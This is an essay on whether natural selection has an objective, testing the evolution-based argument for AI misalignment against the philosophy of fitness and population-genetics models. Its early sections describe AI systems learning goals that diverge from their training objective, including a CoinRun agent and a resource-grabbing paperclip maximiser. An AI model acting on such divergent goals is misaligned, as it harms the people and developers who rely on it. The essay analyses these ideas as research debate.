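# Does natural selection have an objective that human goals could add to or omit?

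## The argument from human evolution and what it assumes

Natural selection is change in a population's heritable traits because some variants leave more copies than others. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat it as an optimization process with an objective, genetic fitness, and describe human motives as a poor match for that objective. They say that people want many things other than fitness, and that hardly anyone wants fitness itself. Whether this description makes sense depends on what objective, if any, natural selection has. Without one, we would need some other standard for saying what human goals add or leave out.

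The standard example is that people enjoy sweet food for its taste. Enjoying sweetness led human ancestors to energy-rich food, which made them more likely to survive and have children. People now also make sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy, and those who like it don't feel that anything has gone wrong. Few people care how many copies of their genes exist, and for most of history nobody knew about genes.

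### How natural selection works

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit those differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Bergstrom, in *Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter, describes the mustard plant *Brassica rapa* in Southern California, where the drought of 2000–2004 cut off late-season rain. Plants that flower early in a drought can set seed before the soil dries out, while late-flowering plants may leave none. If flowering time is heritable, the next generation contains more early-flowering plants, although no plant has changed its flowering time and nothing in the process aims at early flowering. The biologist Douglas Futuyma (2004), in *The Nature of Natural Selection*, calls selection "nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate". He also wants biologists to drop the slogan "survival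 of the fittest", because survival matters to selection only when reproduction follows.

Suppose, for example, that flowering time depended on a single gene with two versions, or alleles, "early" and "late". Suppose also that each copy of the early allele left, on average, 1.2 copies in the next generation for every 1.0 left by a copy of the late allele. The ratio of early to late copies would then grow by a factor of 1.2 each generation. If the early allele started at 10% of all copies and the two averages stayed the same, it would reach about 41% after ten generations and 81% after twenty.

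Those averages are the fitnesses of the two alleles. Fitness is the expected contribution of an individual, a genotype (the combination of alleles that an individual carries) or an allele to the next generation, so a statement about fitness is incomplete unless it specifies which of these it describes. The argument about AI usually concerns inclusive fitness, which is an individual's own reproduction, excluding any that is due to others' help, plus its effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so if a woman's help lets her full sister raise two extra children, it adds as much to the woman's inclusive fitness as one more child of her own.

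Three more terms come from AI. An outer optimizer is a process that shapes a mind or model from outside, such as natural selection or a training algorithm. Most current AI training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the billions of numbers inside a model, in whatever direction improves its score. A training loss is the written function that supplies the score. A learned goal is something the resulting mind or model pursues, and for humans the term covers both motives shaped by evolution and those picked up within a lifetime.

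### The argument as its proponents give it

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, includes a compact version of the argument. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function does not give it an internal representation of that function that it will keep pursuing in new circumstances. His evidence is human beings. He treats natural selection as outer optimization on a very exact and very simple loss function, which humans do not explicitly pursue. In item 21, he adds that the ancestral environment optimized hominids for relative inclusive fitness "and nothing else".

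Alignment ordinarily means agreement between the goals an AI pursues and the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky extends the word to humans and natural selection. In item 15, he says humans did not break alignment with fitness as soon as they took up farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, but later, when contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst that was very fast by the standards of selection.

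Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) gives a reason to expect the break to come late. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They could not do either for the sake of fitness, since they cannot reason about it. Humans can, but they kept the older motives. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and make them calculate fitness instead. Clever people are also eager to make their beliefs more accurate, Soares notes, but they don't want to rewire their brains so that they eat only in order to reproduce. He concludes that a mind's capabilities carry over to new situations better than its alignment does, because many different tasks teach it the same accurate ways of thinking, while no comparable pressure pulls it towards one particular goal.

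An earlier essay by Yudkowsky, on the site Read the Sequences, imagines minds plainly unlike human minds, which have fitness as their learned goal. They would have sex only to reproduce and would give up candy once it harmed their chances of reproducing. Women past menopause would look after grandchildren until they became a net drain on resources, and then kill themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In the chapter's story, as *IABIED Book Review* retells it, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that evolution optimizes for inclusive genetic fitness, so humans will care only about that and will have sex only when it leads to offspring. The other correctly predicts that humans will have a collection of drives that went along with fitness in the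 past.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) applies the evolutionary argument to AI. Selection acted on behaviour only indirectly, by favouring people who enjoyed sugar rather than giving them a desire for energy-dense food as such. Developers likewise train an AI by outward signs, such as whether people approve of its answers. An AI with more control over its surroundings might satisfy some odd inner preference as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. The summary also mentions the peacock's tail, but this is a weaker example because biologists explain the tail by its success in attracting mates. The tail makes the bird somewhat less safe without being a departure from fitness, so it supports a different point, that the results of selection are hard to foresee.

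Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection was the outer optimizer that shaped human minds, and its one objective was inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans have learned goals other than fitness, such as good food, sex and the company of people they love, and almost none of them pursue fitness as such.
3. In ancestral conditions, pursuing these goals also served fitness. Once humans had the knowledge and technology to reach them by other routes, the two came apart.
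4. AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, because in both an outer optimizer changes the inside of a system according to its outward results.
5. So an AI that people train on some objective will probably end up with different goals, and the difference will show when the AI gains options that it lacked in training.

Premise 2 is the most secure. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* is a dialogue between Jacob Cannell, who thinks evolution aligned humans rather well, and a critic of that view. It contains a useful test, which is whether a person would obviously have had more descendants if they had been trying to. For many people the answer is yes. Few men show much interest in donating sperm, for example, though it would be an easy way to have many children. Cannell replies that some men go to extraordinary lengths to do it, and that a brain running on about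 20 watts can only pursue fitness through stand-ins. Both points may be true, but fitness would still not be a common motive.

Premise 4 is more doubtful, and the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, raises some of the doubts itself. It says that selection and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters" to get a required behaviour. But selection has to work through a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent changes every parameter of the model directly. The supplement predicts that this difference will make AIs less like humans, so it does not present the difference as reassuring.

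How much the argument proves depends on how strongly one reads its conclusion. A modest reading is that training a mind for something does not guarantee that it will want that thing. One counterexample establishes this, and even the optimist grants it in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate between a pessimist and an optimist about AI. The counterexample doesn't have to come from evolution. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got it.

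The word "probably" in step 5 needs more support. Yudkowsky argues that humans are the only case so far in which an outer optimizer produced general intelligence, and that people who dismiss this case have nothing equally relevant to offer instead. That is a reason to take the case seriously, but it is still only one case, and how much it supports step 5 depends on whether premise 1 describes it correctly.

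### Added and omitted goals

Writers in this debate generally use one word, misalignment, for any gap between an objective and the goals the process produces. The gap can include both added and omitted goals. These are defined relative to a reference objective, which is the standard against which one compares learned goals. An added, or spurious, goal is a learned goal that gives weight to something that has no weight in the reference objective. An omitted goal is something that has weight in the reference objective but none in the learned goals. In CoinRun the reference objective is reaching the coin, so on the natural reading of the AI's behaviour, reaching the end of the level is an added goal and reaching the coin is an omitted one. If fitness is the reference objective, enjoyment of sucralose would be an added goal for humans, and spreading one's genes would be an omitted goal for nearly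 everyone.

Adding a goal and omitting one often occur together, but either can occur alone. A person who cared about both gene copies and music would have added a goal without omitting any. Someone who cared only about the number of their own children would have added nothing, but would have omitted the part of inclusive fitness that concerns other relatives.

An added goal does harm by competing for resources. Yudkowsky's standard example, in MIRI's list, is an AI that wants paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but they are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips. The book makes the same point about an AI that would want matter and energy spent on its "weird and alien ends". The harm depends on the weight of the added goal and on how many resources are available. A mind that cared about human welfare and a little about paperclips might leave people with nearly everything.

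Omitting a goal differs from adding one because it leaves something unprotected. *IABIED Book Review* quotes an older essay, *Value is Fragile*, which imagines a mind with every human value except the value of subjective experience. Such a mind might fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* generalizes this to a rule that strong optimization will not preserve anything the optimizer does not explicitly value. The pessimist then applies the rule to DNA, asking why people would keep the molecule if they could one day move their minds to a better storage medium.

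Human gene copies have done very well, however, even though almost nobody was looking after them. Cannell puts humanity's success on this measure more than four orders of magnitude above that of a typical great ape species, and concludes that any misalignment has had little effect. His critic answers that people wanted technology and power for other reasons and the extra gene copies were a side effect, so the numbers are weak evidence of what humans will do when they no longer need the copies. The critic has the better case on the narrow question of whether people value gene copies, but Cannell's figures are a reason not to assume that whatever people's goals omit will be lost.

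### Three assumptions

The claim that humans added goals to fitness or omitted it assumes a single determinate reference objective. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* objects that fitness may be just a name for whatever selection favoured. We say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, and by the same standard, the optimist argues, selection optimized humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. Human motives seem much closer to that list than to fitness. Even people who accept fitness as the objective disagree about whose fitness counts. Cannell measures the success of the species, while his critic measures that of the individual's genes. The critic begins their dialogue by defending the charge of misalignment, but by the end doubts that evolution has a utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how much an agent wants them) at all.

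The argument also assumes that one can compare the reference objective with human motives item by item. But inclusive fitness is a single quantity that many human motives jointly affect, and its definition doesn't settle which motives count as part of the objective. If only reproduction counts, then hunger and the fear of falling, which helped keep people's ancestors alive, are added goals just as much as a taste for sucralose is. If every motive that used to serve reproduction counts, most of the supposed additions disappear.

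The last assumption is that departing from the objective is an error. "Broke alignment" implies failure, which fits a company whose AI turns out to want something the company never intended. On Futuyma's description, natural selection involves no one who intended anything. The forecast about AI might still hold without this assumption, since a process can reliably produce minds that pursue something other than what it selected for, whether or not anyone had intentions for them.

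## Whether fitness is the thing selected for or a measure of selection

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* suspected that fitness is only a name for whatever selection favoured. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, uses a similar idea to argue against the premise that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness.

His first premise is that selection acts on particular traits, such as colour. Pale peppered moths were once the most common kind in England because birds had trouble spotting them. When factory soot blackened some cities, dark moths became harder to spot than pale ones and grew common there. After the pollution fell, pale moths became the most common again.

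Sotala's next premise is that the favoured traits change with circumstances, sometimes into their opposites. Thick fur helps an animal in a cold climate and burdens it once the climate warms. Changes in the population itself can also change which traits are favoured. Some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote that protects them, and making both takes energy. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin kills enough competitors to be worth the energy. Once all the survivors are immune, bacteria that stop making the toxin save energy and spread. Once the toxin is gone, bacteria that also stop making the antidote do even better, and then a toxin-maker can invade again. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Such selection can lower the population's average fitness.

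The last premise is that a fitness value measures how strongly selection favours a variant, whatever its traits are. Biologists can calculate one for every variant at every stage of these stories. Sotala concludes that "optimized for fitness" does not name any one thing that selection pushed human minds towards, so nobody should expect those minds to pursue fitness. He does expect them to pursue the particular things selection favoured, such as caring for offspring, and thinks people mostly still do.

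### A breeder who likes pale moths

Sotala illustrates the last premise with a breeder who replaces the birds. He assumes that a moth's colour depends mainly on one gene with a light allele and a dark allele. The breeder has 100 moths, and 60% of their copies of the gene are light. Judging by eye, the breeder lets all the moths with two light alleles breed, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark alleles. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

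| Alleles | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The original 100 moths carried 120 light copies, two in each of 36 moths and one in each of 48, and 80 dark copies. The light allele's fitness is therefore 5,400 / 120 = 45, and the dark allele's is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The light allele's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. This rise depends on the ratio of the two fitness values, about 1.38, rather than on their size. If each moth had passed on 200 copies, the values would be 90 and 65, and the share would still rise to 67.5%. The ratio depends on how strict the breeder is.

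Sotala says it would be odd to describe this breeder as optimizing the moths for fitness. The breeder wants light moths and may never have heard of fitness. Suppose the breeder had preferred dark moths and been just as strict, taking all 16 of the darkest, 36 of the mixed ones and 18 of the lightest. The dark allele's fitness would then be 42.5 and the light allele's 30. Which allele is fitter depends on the breeder's preference, which existed before any fitness value did.

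The arithmetic is the same whether a breeder or birds do the choosing, so Sotala infers that natural selection doesn't optimize for fitness either. This inference is the weakest step in his argument. As one critic replied, cause and effect are different in the two cases. A breeder can pick a colour at random and then arrange the moths' lives so that this colour has the highest fitness. In the wild, the soot and the birds come first, and the colour that spreads is whichever one helps moths survive and reproduce. Dark moths would have stopped spreading as soon as darkness stopped helping. It is therefore more plausible that selection was for survival and reproduction than for any particular colour. The equations can't settle this because they don't include the reasons some moths breed more than others.

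### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober used one of his son's toys to draw a distinction in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017), a blog post, quotes his description. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of plastic discs. The holes in the top disc are very big, and they get smaller with each disc below. When someone shakes the toy, balls of different sizes drop from the top until they reach holes too small for them, so the smallest end up at the bottom. The balls also differ in colour, and all the smallest ones are green.

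Green balls reach the bottom, so there is selection *of* green balls. But whether a ball fits through a hole depends only on its size. A small red ball would also drop through, and a large green one would get stuck, so the toy selects *for* smallness, not greenness. There is selection for a property if having it causes success, and selection of every property that the successful happen to have. *From Toys to Games* connects this distinction with pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. A trait that doesn't help the organism can then spread as a by-product of one that does.

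By Sober's definition, there is selection for fitness only if being fitter causes an organism to reproduce more. Fitness can't cause a moth to leave more copies if it is simply the number of copies the moth leaves, but it might if it is something the moth already has before it reproduces, like its colour.

### The tautology charge

Opponents of Darwin have long exploited the definition of fitness as reproductive success. If "the fittest" means the organisms that leave the most offspring, then saying that the fittest leave the most offspring is true by definition and explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that biologists have often reinforced this charge. C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". Sotala comes close to the same definition when he says that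 whatever gets selected has the highest fitness by definition. This holds in his moth example because he left out chance, but in a real population an allele can spread by luck.

Philosophers usually answer the charge by treating fitness as a propensity, a tendency that something has even if it never shows. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a moth can be well equipped to have many offspring but die in a storm before having any. On an early version of this view, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. The claim that dark moths are fitter than pale ones in a sooty city is then about their chances, and it can be true even if they don't leave more offspring.

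It is harder to say exactly which tendency fitness is. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. One organism has two offspring every year, and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but if their descendants keep to the same patterns, after ten generations the first line has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members and the second has 3⁵ = 243. (The entry prints 512 for the first line, which is one doubling short.) Variation is a disadvantage here, but it can be an advantage when average fitness is low. Brandon therefore defined fitness as the expected number of offspring minus a correction for variation, and left the form of the correction to be determined case by case. The encyclopedia objects that this gives many measures of fitness but no definition of it.

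Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a single formula in 2013. In slightly simplified notation it is:

F = exp( lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) × E[ln N(t)] )

N(t) is the number of descendants an organism has at a future time t, and E is the average over all its possible lines of descent, weighted by probability. F is the factor by which the line typically multiplies per generation in the long run. It is 2 for Brandon's steady organism and √3, about 1.73, for the variable one. If each member of a line is certain to have exactly one offspring, F is 1. If each member instead has an even chance of having no offspring or two, F is 0, because the line will almost certainly die out eventually. The formula works only under certain conditions, including that the population's size doesn't fluctuate chaotically.

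This kind of propensity view answers the tautology charge because it doesn't define the fitter organism as the one that in fact leaves more offspring. Mayne (2023) argues in *The conceptual foundation of the propensity interpretation of fitness* that the view doesn't require physics to be indeterministic at the smallest scale. But the propensity view doesn't make fitness a cause over and above an organism's traits. A glass breaks because it is fragile, and its fragility depends on how its molecules hold together. Similarly, a moth's fitness depends on its colour, the rest of its body, and the birds and tree trunks around it.

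Another answer to the charge is that evolutionary theory contains much more than the slogan. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, accept that Darwin's general principle is a mathematical truth: heritable traits which lead to more descendants will spread. But they add that this principle isn't enough to explain evolution. The geneticist R. A. Fisher showed that if offspring were a blend of their parents, as Darwin believed, variation would usually disappear too quickly to sustain large changes. Selection can sustain larger changes because parents actually pass on genes whole, a discovery about inheritance that nobody could have deduced from the meaning of "fittest".

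### Fitness as a statistic

Matthen and Ariew also deny that fitness is a cause in the way defenders of the propensity view suppose. They think biologists use the word for two things, which they call vernacular fitness and predictive fitness. Vernacular fitness is an organism's overall competitive advantage from its heritable traits. It allows comparisons but has no numerical value. Predictive fitness is the quantity in the equations of population genetics, the expected rate at which a gene or trait will increase relative to its rivals. They compare it with the expected return on an investment, which is an estimate of the investment's growth and not a cause of it.

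Matthen and Ariew use an investment account to show what selection looks like on this view. Someone puts $100 into a fund that grows by 6% a year and $100 into another that grows by 2%. The account as a whole grows at 4% at first, at 4.04% after one year, and at more than 5% after forty, when the faster fund holds over four fifths of the money. The growth rate rises because the faster fund becomes a larger part of the total. Nobody moves money between the funds, and nothing acts on the account to raise its growth rate. Matthen and Ariew say that natural selection, too, is the total of many separate births and deaths, each with its own causes.

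Matthen and Ariew mainly criticize Sober's comparison of evolutionary theory with Newton's mechanics. Sober treats selection, mutation, migration and drift (random change in how common alleles are) as forces that act on a population and together produce the change biologists observe. Matthen and Ariew reply that these factors can't be separated and added as forces can. Gravity has a definite strength even when no other force is present, and physicists measure it in the same units as electrical force. Selection always works through some system of inheritance, so it makes no sense to ask what it would do alone. Drift isn't a separate force either. If a fair coin comes up heads four times in a row, the explanation is the same set-up that would have explained two heads and two tails, with no additional push from chance.

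Forces can be added together, but Matthen and Ariew know of no general way to combine a species' traits into a single fitness value. Their example is an imagined species that cares for its young, resists malaria and is rather weak but very quick. Population geneticists have to count offspring and estimate fitness from the counts, which supports Sotala's claim that fitness is a measure of selection.

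According to the encyclopedia, the purely statistical view has its own difficulty. If biologists expect one type to leave seven offspring for every three left by another, but find that each has left five, either chance interfered or the expectation was wrong. If the expectation came only from earlier counts, chance may have distorted those too, and still earlier counts have the same problem. The biologists need to examine the organisms themselves and find out, for instance, whether birds see one type more easily. The encyclopedia concludes that the theory still needs something like vernacular fitness, despite its vagueness. This is a good argument that selection involves real causes, but they are causes such as a moth's colour and a bird's eyesight.

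Other philosophers, including Roberta Millstein, hold that selection is a cause that acts on whole populations. Sober later took a similar position in *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is*. His toy shows why someone might accept both halves of that title. All the small balls are green and all the green balls are small, so the two properties have the same rate of success, although only smallness helps a ball fall. A property's rate of success therefore doesn't show what the property itself does. But differences in success among the balls could still explain why the mixture at the bottom differs from the mixture at the top. Even if Sober is right, the cause is variation within a population, which is not a goal that any member could have or lack.

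Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin took the criticism further in *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004). They argued that fitness in Darwin's sense, how well an organism suits its environment, belongs to a different kind of explanation from the reproductive rates of population genetics, and that biologists can't measure both on one scale. If so, no single concept of fitness can serve all of evolutionary theory.

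A simple case shows how hard it is to find even one adequate numerical measure. Suppose members of an early-breeding type each have two offspring at age one and then die, while members of a late-breeding type each have two offspring at age two and then die. The early type doubles every year and the late type only every two years, so the early type takes over. If conditions are so bad that both types average half an offspring each, the early type halves every year and the late type only every two years, so the late type takes over. The number of offspring per lifetime is the same for both types in each case, so it predicts neither outcome.

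Biologists have several exact measures of fitness, and which one gives the right prediction depends on the case. This counts against Yudkowsky's description of fitness as a very exact and very simple loss function. Pence and Ramsey's formula is a serious attempt at a single measure, but it isn't simple, because it requires the probability of every possible future of an organism's descendants.

### One strategy for every environment

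Another of Sotala's critics accepts that selection keeps favouring different traits, but thinks that a single description can cover them all. Selection favours long fur in cold places and short fur in warm ones. In both places it also favours the rule "long fur if it is cold, short fur otherwise", and some animals follow a rule like this. Adding a clause for every other circumstance would produce one enormous strategy that selection had favoured all along. On this critic's view, favouring that strategy is the same thing as favouring inclusive fitness.

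The critic who objected to the breeder example makes a similar point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A tactic that beats weak opponents might help AlphaGo at first, then stop helping once they learn to defend against it. The useful tactics change during training, but the aim of winning stays the same. Sotala answers that the bacteria are different because selection first favours making the toxin and later favours not making it. He compares this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning until it wins consistently, and then rewarding it for losing.

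That answer doesn't work, because the toxin corresponds to a tactic, not to winning. At every stage of the cycle, the bacteria that spread are those that leave more copies. A bacterium that made the toxin only when its neighbours had no antidote could do well throughout the cycle, if detecting their defences didn't reduce its reproduction too much.

So the critics are right that one description fits every case, and that description is useful. Biologists can use it to apply the same theory to moths and bacteria, and to predict what would have happened in other circumstances. If the moths had had a way of escaping birds that used fewer resources than dark colouring, it would probably have spread. A list of the traits that selection happened to favour wouldn't include that information. We can also use the description to correct Sotala's remark that the traits under selection are, in an important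 sense, chosen at random. The environment may change for reasons that have nothing to do with moths, but once it has changed, which colour does better isn't random.

Selection need not have acted on the enormous strategy as a whole. Imagine a species that has lived in the cold for a million years. Some of its members have the full rule for fur, and others grow long fur whatever the temperature. In the cold they look the same and survive equally well, so selection can't favour the full rule because of its warm-weather clause. If anything, the species will tend to lose that clause, because the machinery for it uses energy and selection doesn't remove mutations that damage it. The critic who proposed the strategy admits that species lose adaptations they don't use. In Sober's terms, there is selection for long fur in the cold, and there may also be selection of animals that would have coped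 with heat. The warm-weather clause is like the green colour of the small balls. There can be selection for it only if the animals also live through warm periods, and no species has lived through every possible environment.

The comparison with Go has a similar limit. Anyone who knows the rules can tell who won a finished game without knowing which version of the program the training process kept. Winning is therefore distinct from surviving training and can help explain it. Leaving more copies can't explain in the same way why a variant lasts, because a variant lasts by leaving copies. The explanation for why a particular moth left more copies than its neighbours has to come from its traits and surroundings.

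The same critic uses these limits to explain why humans don't pursue fitness as a goal. A dragonfly's brain is too small to represent inclusive fitness, and a brain large enough to do so would need more energy than a dragonfly's way of life can supply. Humans can understand the idea, but the critic suggests that for most of their evolution, people who tried to calculate what would serve their fitness would have made more mistakes than people with built-in tastes and fears. Selection favoured whatever worked in the conditions of the time with the resources available. On this account, selecting for fitness consists of favouring particular traits, such as a liking for sweetness, so nobody in evolution's place could have selected for fitness itself without selecting for such traits.

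Sotala hopes that an AI trained steadily towards one goal will be more likely to keep that goal than humans were to pursue fitness. The critic disagrees and predicts that training an AI on human values will produce whatever goals most simply match those values on the training data. That prediction doesn't depend on fitness being a separate cause or on natural selection having an objective.

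## Whether selection raises the average fitness of a population

In Matthen and Ariew's comparison with two investment funds, the growth rate of the whole account rises every year. If selection works the same way, it should raise a population's mean (average) fitness. Mean fitness would then be a natural choice of reference objective, because selection would have a direction even though nobody chose it.

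In 1932, the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured selection as moving a population across an adaptive landscape. Each point represents a possible genetic make-up of the population, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak. Frank (2011) explains in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* that Wright mainly wanted to show how a population could leave one peak for a higher one. Wright thought that chance changes could take a small, partly isolated group down into a valley, and that selection could then move it up a higher peak.

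Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates two claims within this picture:

- **MAX-A:** a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. (An equilibrium is a state in which the population stops changing, and it is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.)
- **MAX-B:** when a population is not at equilibrium, selection reliably drives it towards greater mean fitness, even if something else keeps it from reaching a maximum.

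Either claim could be true without the other. A population's average fitness might always rise but stop before reaching a maximum, or every maximum might be stable although selection rarely brought a population to one. Birch's other two claims, MAX-C and MAX-D, are about individual organisms. Birch notes that ecology textbooks often assume that selection maximizes fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify this. One of them, A. W. F. Edwards, called hill-climbing metaphors "too crude" for the complexities of inheritance.

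### One gene with constant fitnesses

Both claims hold in a simple kind of model. A single gene affects fitness, organisms mate at random, and selection acts only through survival. The fitness of each genotype also stays the same however common it becomes. For this case Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, derives a formula of Wright's. If p is the share of one of two alleles and w̄ is mean fitness, then selection changes p in one generation by

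Δp = [p(1 − p) / 2w̄] × dw̄/dp

The last factor is the slope of the landscape, or how fast mean fitness rises as the allele becomes more common. The part in square brackets is positive as long as both alleles are present. So the allele spreads where the slope is positive and declines where it is negative, and mean fitness rises in both cases.

*The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen 2018) recalculates a numerical example from *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Ewens and Lessard 2015). Organisms with two copies of the favoured allele have a fitness of 1.1, those with one copy 1.0, and those with none 0.9. The allele starts at a frequency of 40%. After five generations of random mating, its frequency has risen to 52.8% and mean fitness has risen from 0.98 to about 1.006.

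Bourrat adds that the result still holds if the gene has more than two alleles, but that it can fail if any of the other conditions is not met. The result holds for the two funds for similar reasons. Each fund grows at its own rate regardless of the other, and dollars from the two funds don't have to combine to produce next year's money.

### Two genes that work together

In 1964 P. A. P. Moran studied a model in which two genes affect fitness. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin 1973) lists three results that Moran proved: mean fitness doesn't depend on allele frequencies alone, the states in which the population stops changing don't generally match the level points of mean fitness, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next. The first result is a problem for any fitness landscape plotted only against allele frequencies, because a single point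 can then have several heights, each a different value of mean fitness.

Sexual reproduction can lower mean fitness by breaking up good combinations of genes. In a simpler case than Moran's, organisms carry one copy of each of two genes, with alleles A or a and B or b. AB and ab have a fitness of 2, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 1. At first half the population is AB and half is ab, so mean fitness is 2. If they mate at random, half of the matings are between an AB and an ab. Offspring take each gene independently from either parent with equal chance, so half the offspring of these mixed matings are Ab or aB. These offspring make up a quarter of the new generation, so mean fitness drops to 1.75.

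Selection now favours the good combinations. If offspring were exact copies of their parents, mean fitness would recover to about 1.86, but mating breaks up these combinations again and mean fitness falls to about 1.68. A defender of MAX-B could fairly reply that selection raised mean fitness in this case and the reshuffling of genes lowered it by more, but it remains true that a population's mean fitness doesn't reliably rise.

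Another quantity may change more steadily than mean fitness. *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models* (Hastings, 1987) analyses a class of two-gene models in which an intermediate trait value is best. In these models, the population's average trait value moves steadily towards the best value, although mean fitness doesn't rise steadily.

### When fitness depends on the rest of the population

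Frequency-dependent selection can lower mean fitness with no help from mating, mutation or chance. Suppose organisms reproduce without mating, and offspring always have their parent's type. Some are helpers and some are not, and they meet at random. Everyone would have two offspring without any helping. Help from others adds up to three more, in proportion to the share of helpers in the population, x. Being a helper costs one offspring. The fitnesses are therefore:

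helper: 1 + 3x  
non-helper: 2 + 3x

Mean fitness is x(1 + 3x) + (1 − x)(2 + 3x) = 2 + 2x. It would be 4 if everyone helped and 2 if nobody did. The share of helpers in the next generation is x(1 + 3x) / (2 + 2x). If helpers start at 99%, the population develops like this:

| Generation | Share of helpers | Fitness of a helper | Fitness of a non-helper | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 3.97 | 4.97 | 3.98 |
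| 10 | 91.0% | 3.73 | 4.73 | 3.82 |
| 15 | 74.6% | 3.24 | 4.24 | 3.49 |
| 20 | 39.3% | 2.18 | 3.18 | 2.79 |
| 25 | 5.8% | 1.17 | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 1.01 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

Non-helpers receive as much help as helpers do but don't lose an offspring by giving it, so they always have one more offspring than helpers. They take over, although every member of the final population has fewer offspring than a helper had at the start. MAX-B fails because selection lowers mean fitness in every generation. MAX-A fails because the only stable state is the one with no helpers, where mean fitness is at its lowest. A population of only helpers has the highest possible mean fitness but isn't stable, because the first non-helper to appear would have a fitness of 5 while everyone else had 4.

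Selection can also keep a population's mean fitness below the highest level it could reach. In the hawk-dove game, which biologists use to study fighting over resources, a hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves share, and two hawks fight, which reduces their combined number of offspring. In Grafen's version, everyone starts with five offspring, the resource adds 2.5, and a fight removes 5 from the two hawks' combined total. In a population of doves, everyone has a fitness of 6.25. A hawk among them has a higher fitness, so hawks spread until they are half the population. Hawks and doves then both have a fitness of 5.625. Mean fitness would rise if there were fewer hawks, but selection would increase their share to half again.

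Selection can even lead a population to a fitness minimum, where a small change in either direction would be an advantage. This happens at evolutionary branching points. Suppose a species of bird eats seeds of various sizes, and medium seeds are the most plentiful. Selection may bring the whole species to medium-sized beaks. But once all the birds compete for medium seeds, a bird with a slightly smaller or larger beak might have more to eat. Birch explains that a population can approach such a point steadily and then split into groups that evolve in different directions. The point is stable in that nearby populations move towards it, but a population that reaches it does not resist new mutants.

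Even Bourrat, who would like to rescue the link between selection and adaptation, denies that frequency dependence is rare, which makes these cases more important. He cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who expected frequency dependence wherever disease, predators, competition for resources or differences in behaviour affect fitness. Humans live in groups and affect one another's fitness in all these ways, so it would be unsafe to assume that the constant-fitness model describes their evolution.

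### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He wrote that an organism's rate of increase in fitness equals "its genetic variance in fitness". Variance measures how much a quantity differs between members of a population, and it can't be negative. The theorem therefore seemed to prove that selection never lowers mean fitness, which would establish MAX-B.

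Fisher didn't take his fundamental theorem to mean that selection always raises mean fitness. He rejected Wright's landscape, partly because selection acts on individuals and not on the average condition of a group, and he constructed an example in which mean fitness falls. For about forty years, most biologists still took the theorem to be about mean fitness and concluded that it was true only under special conditions. In 1972 George Price showed that Fisher had meant only part of the change in mean fitness, and in 1989 Warren Ewens gave a full proof of this version.

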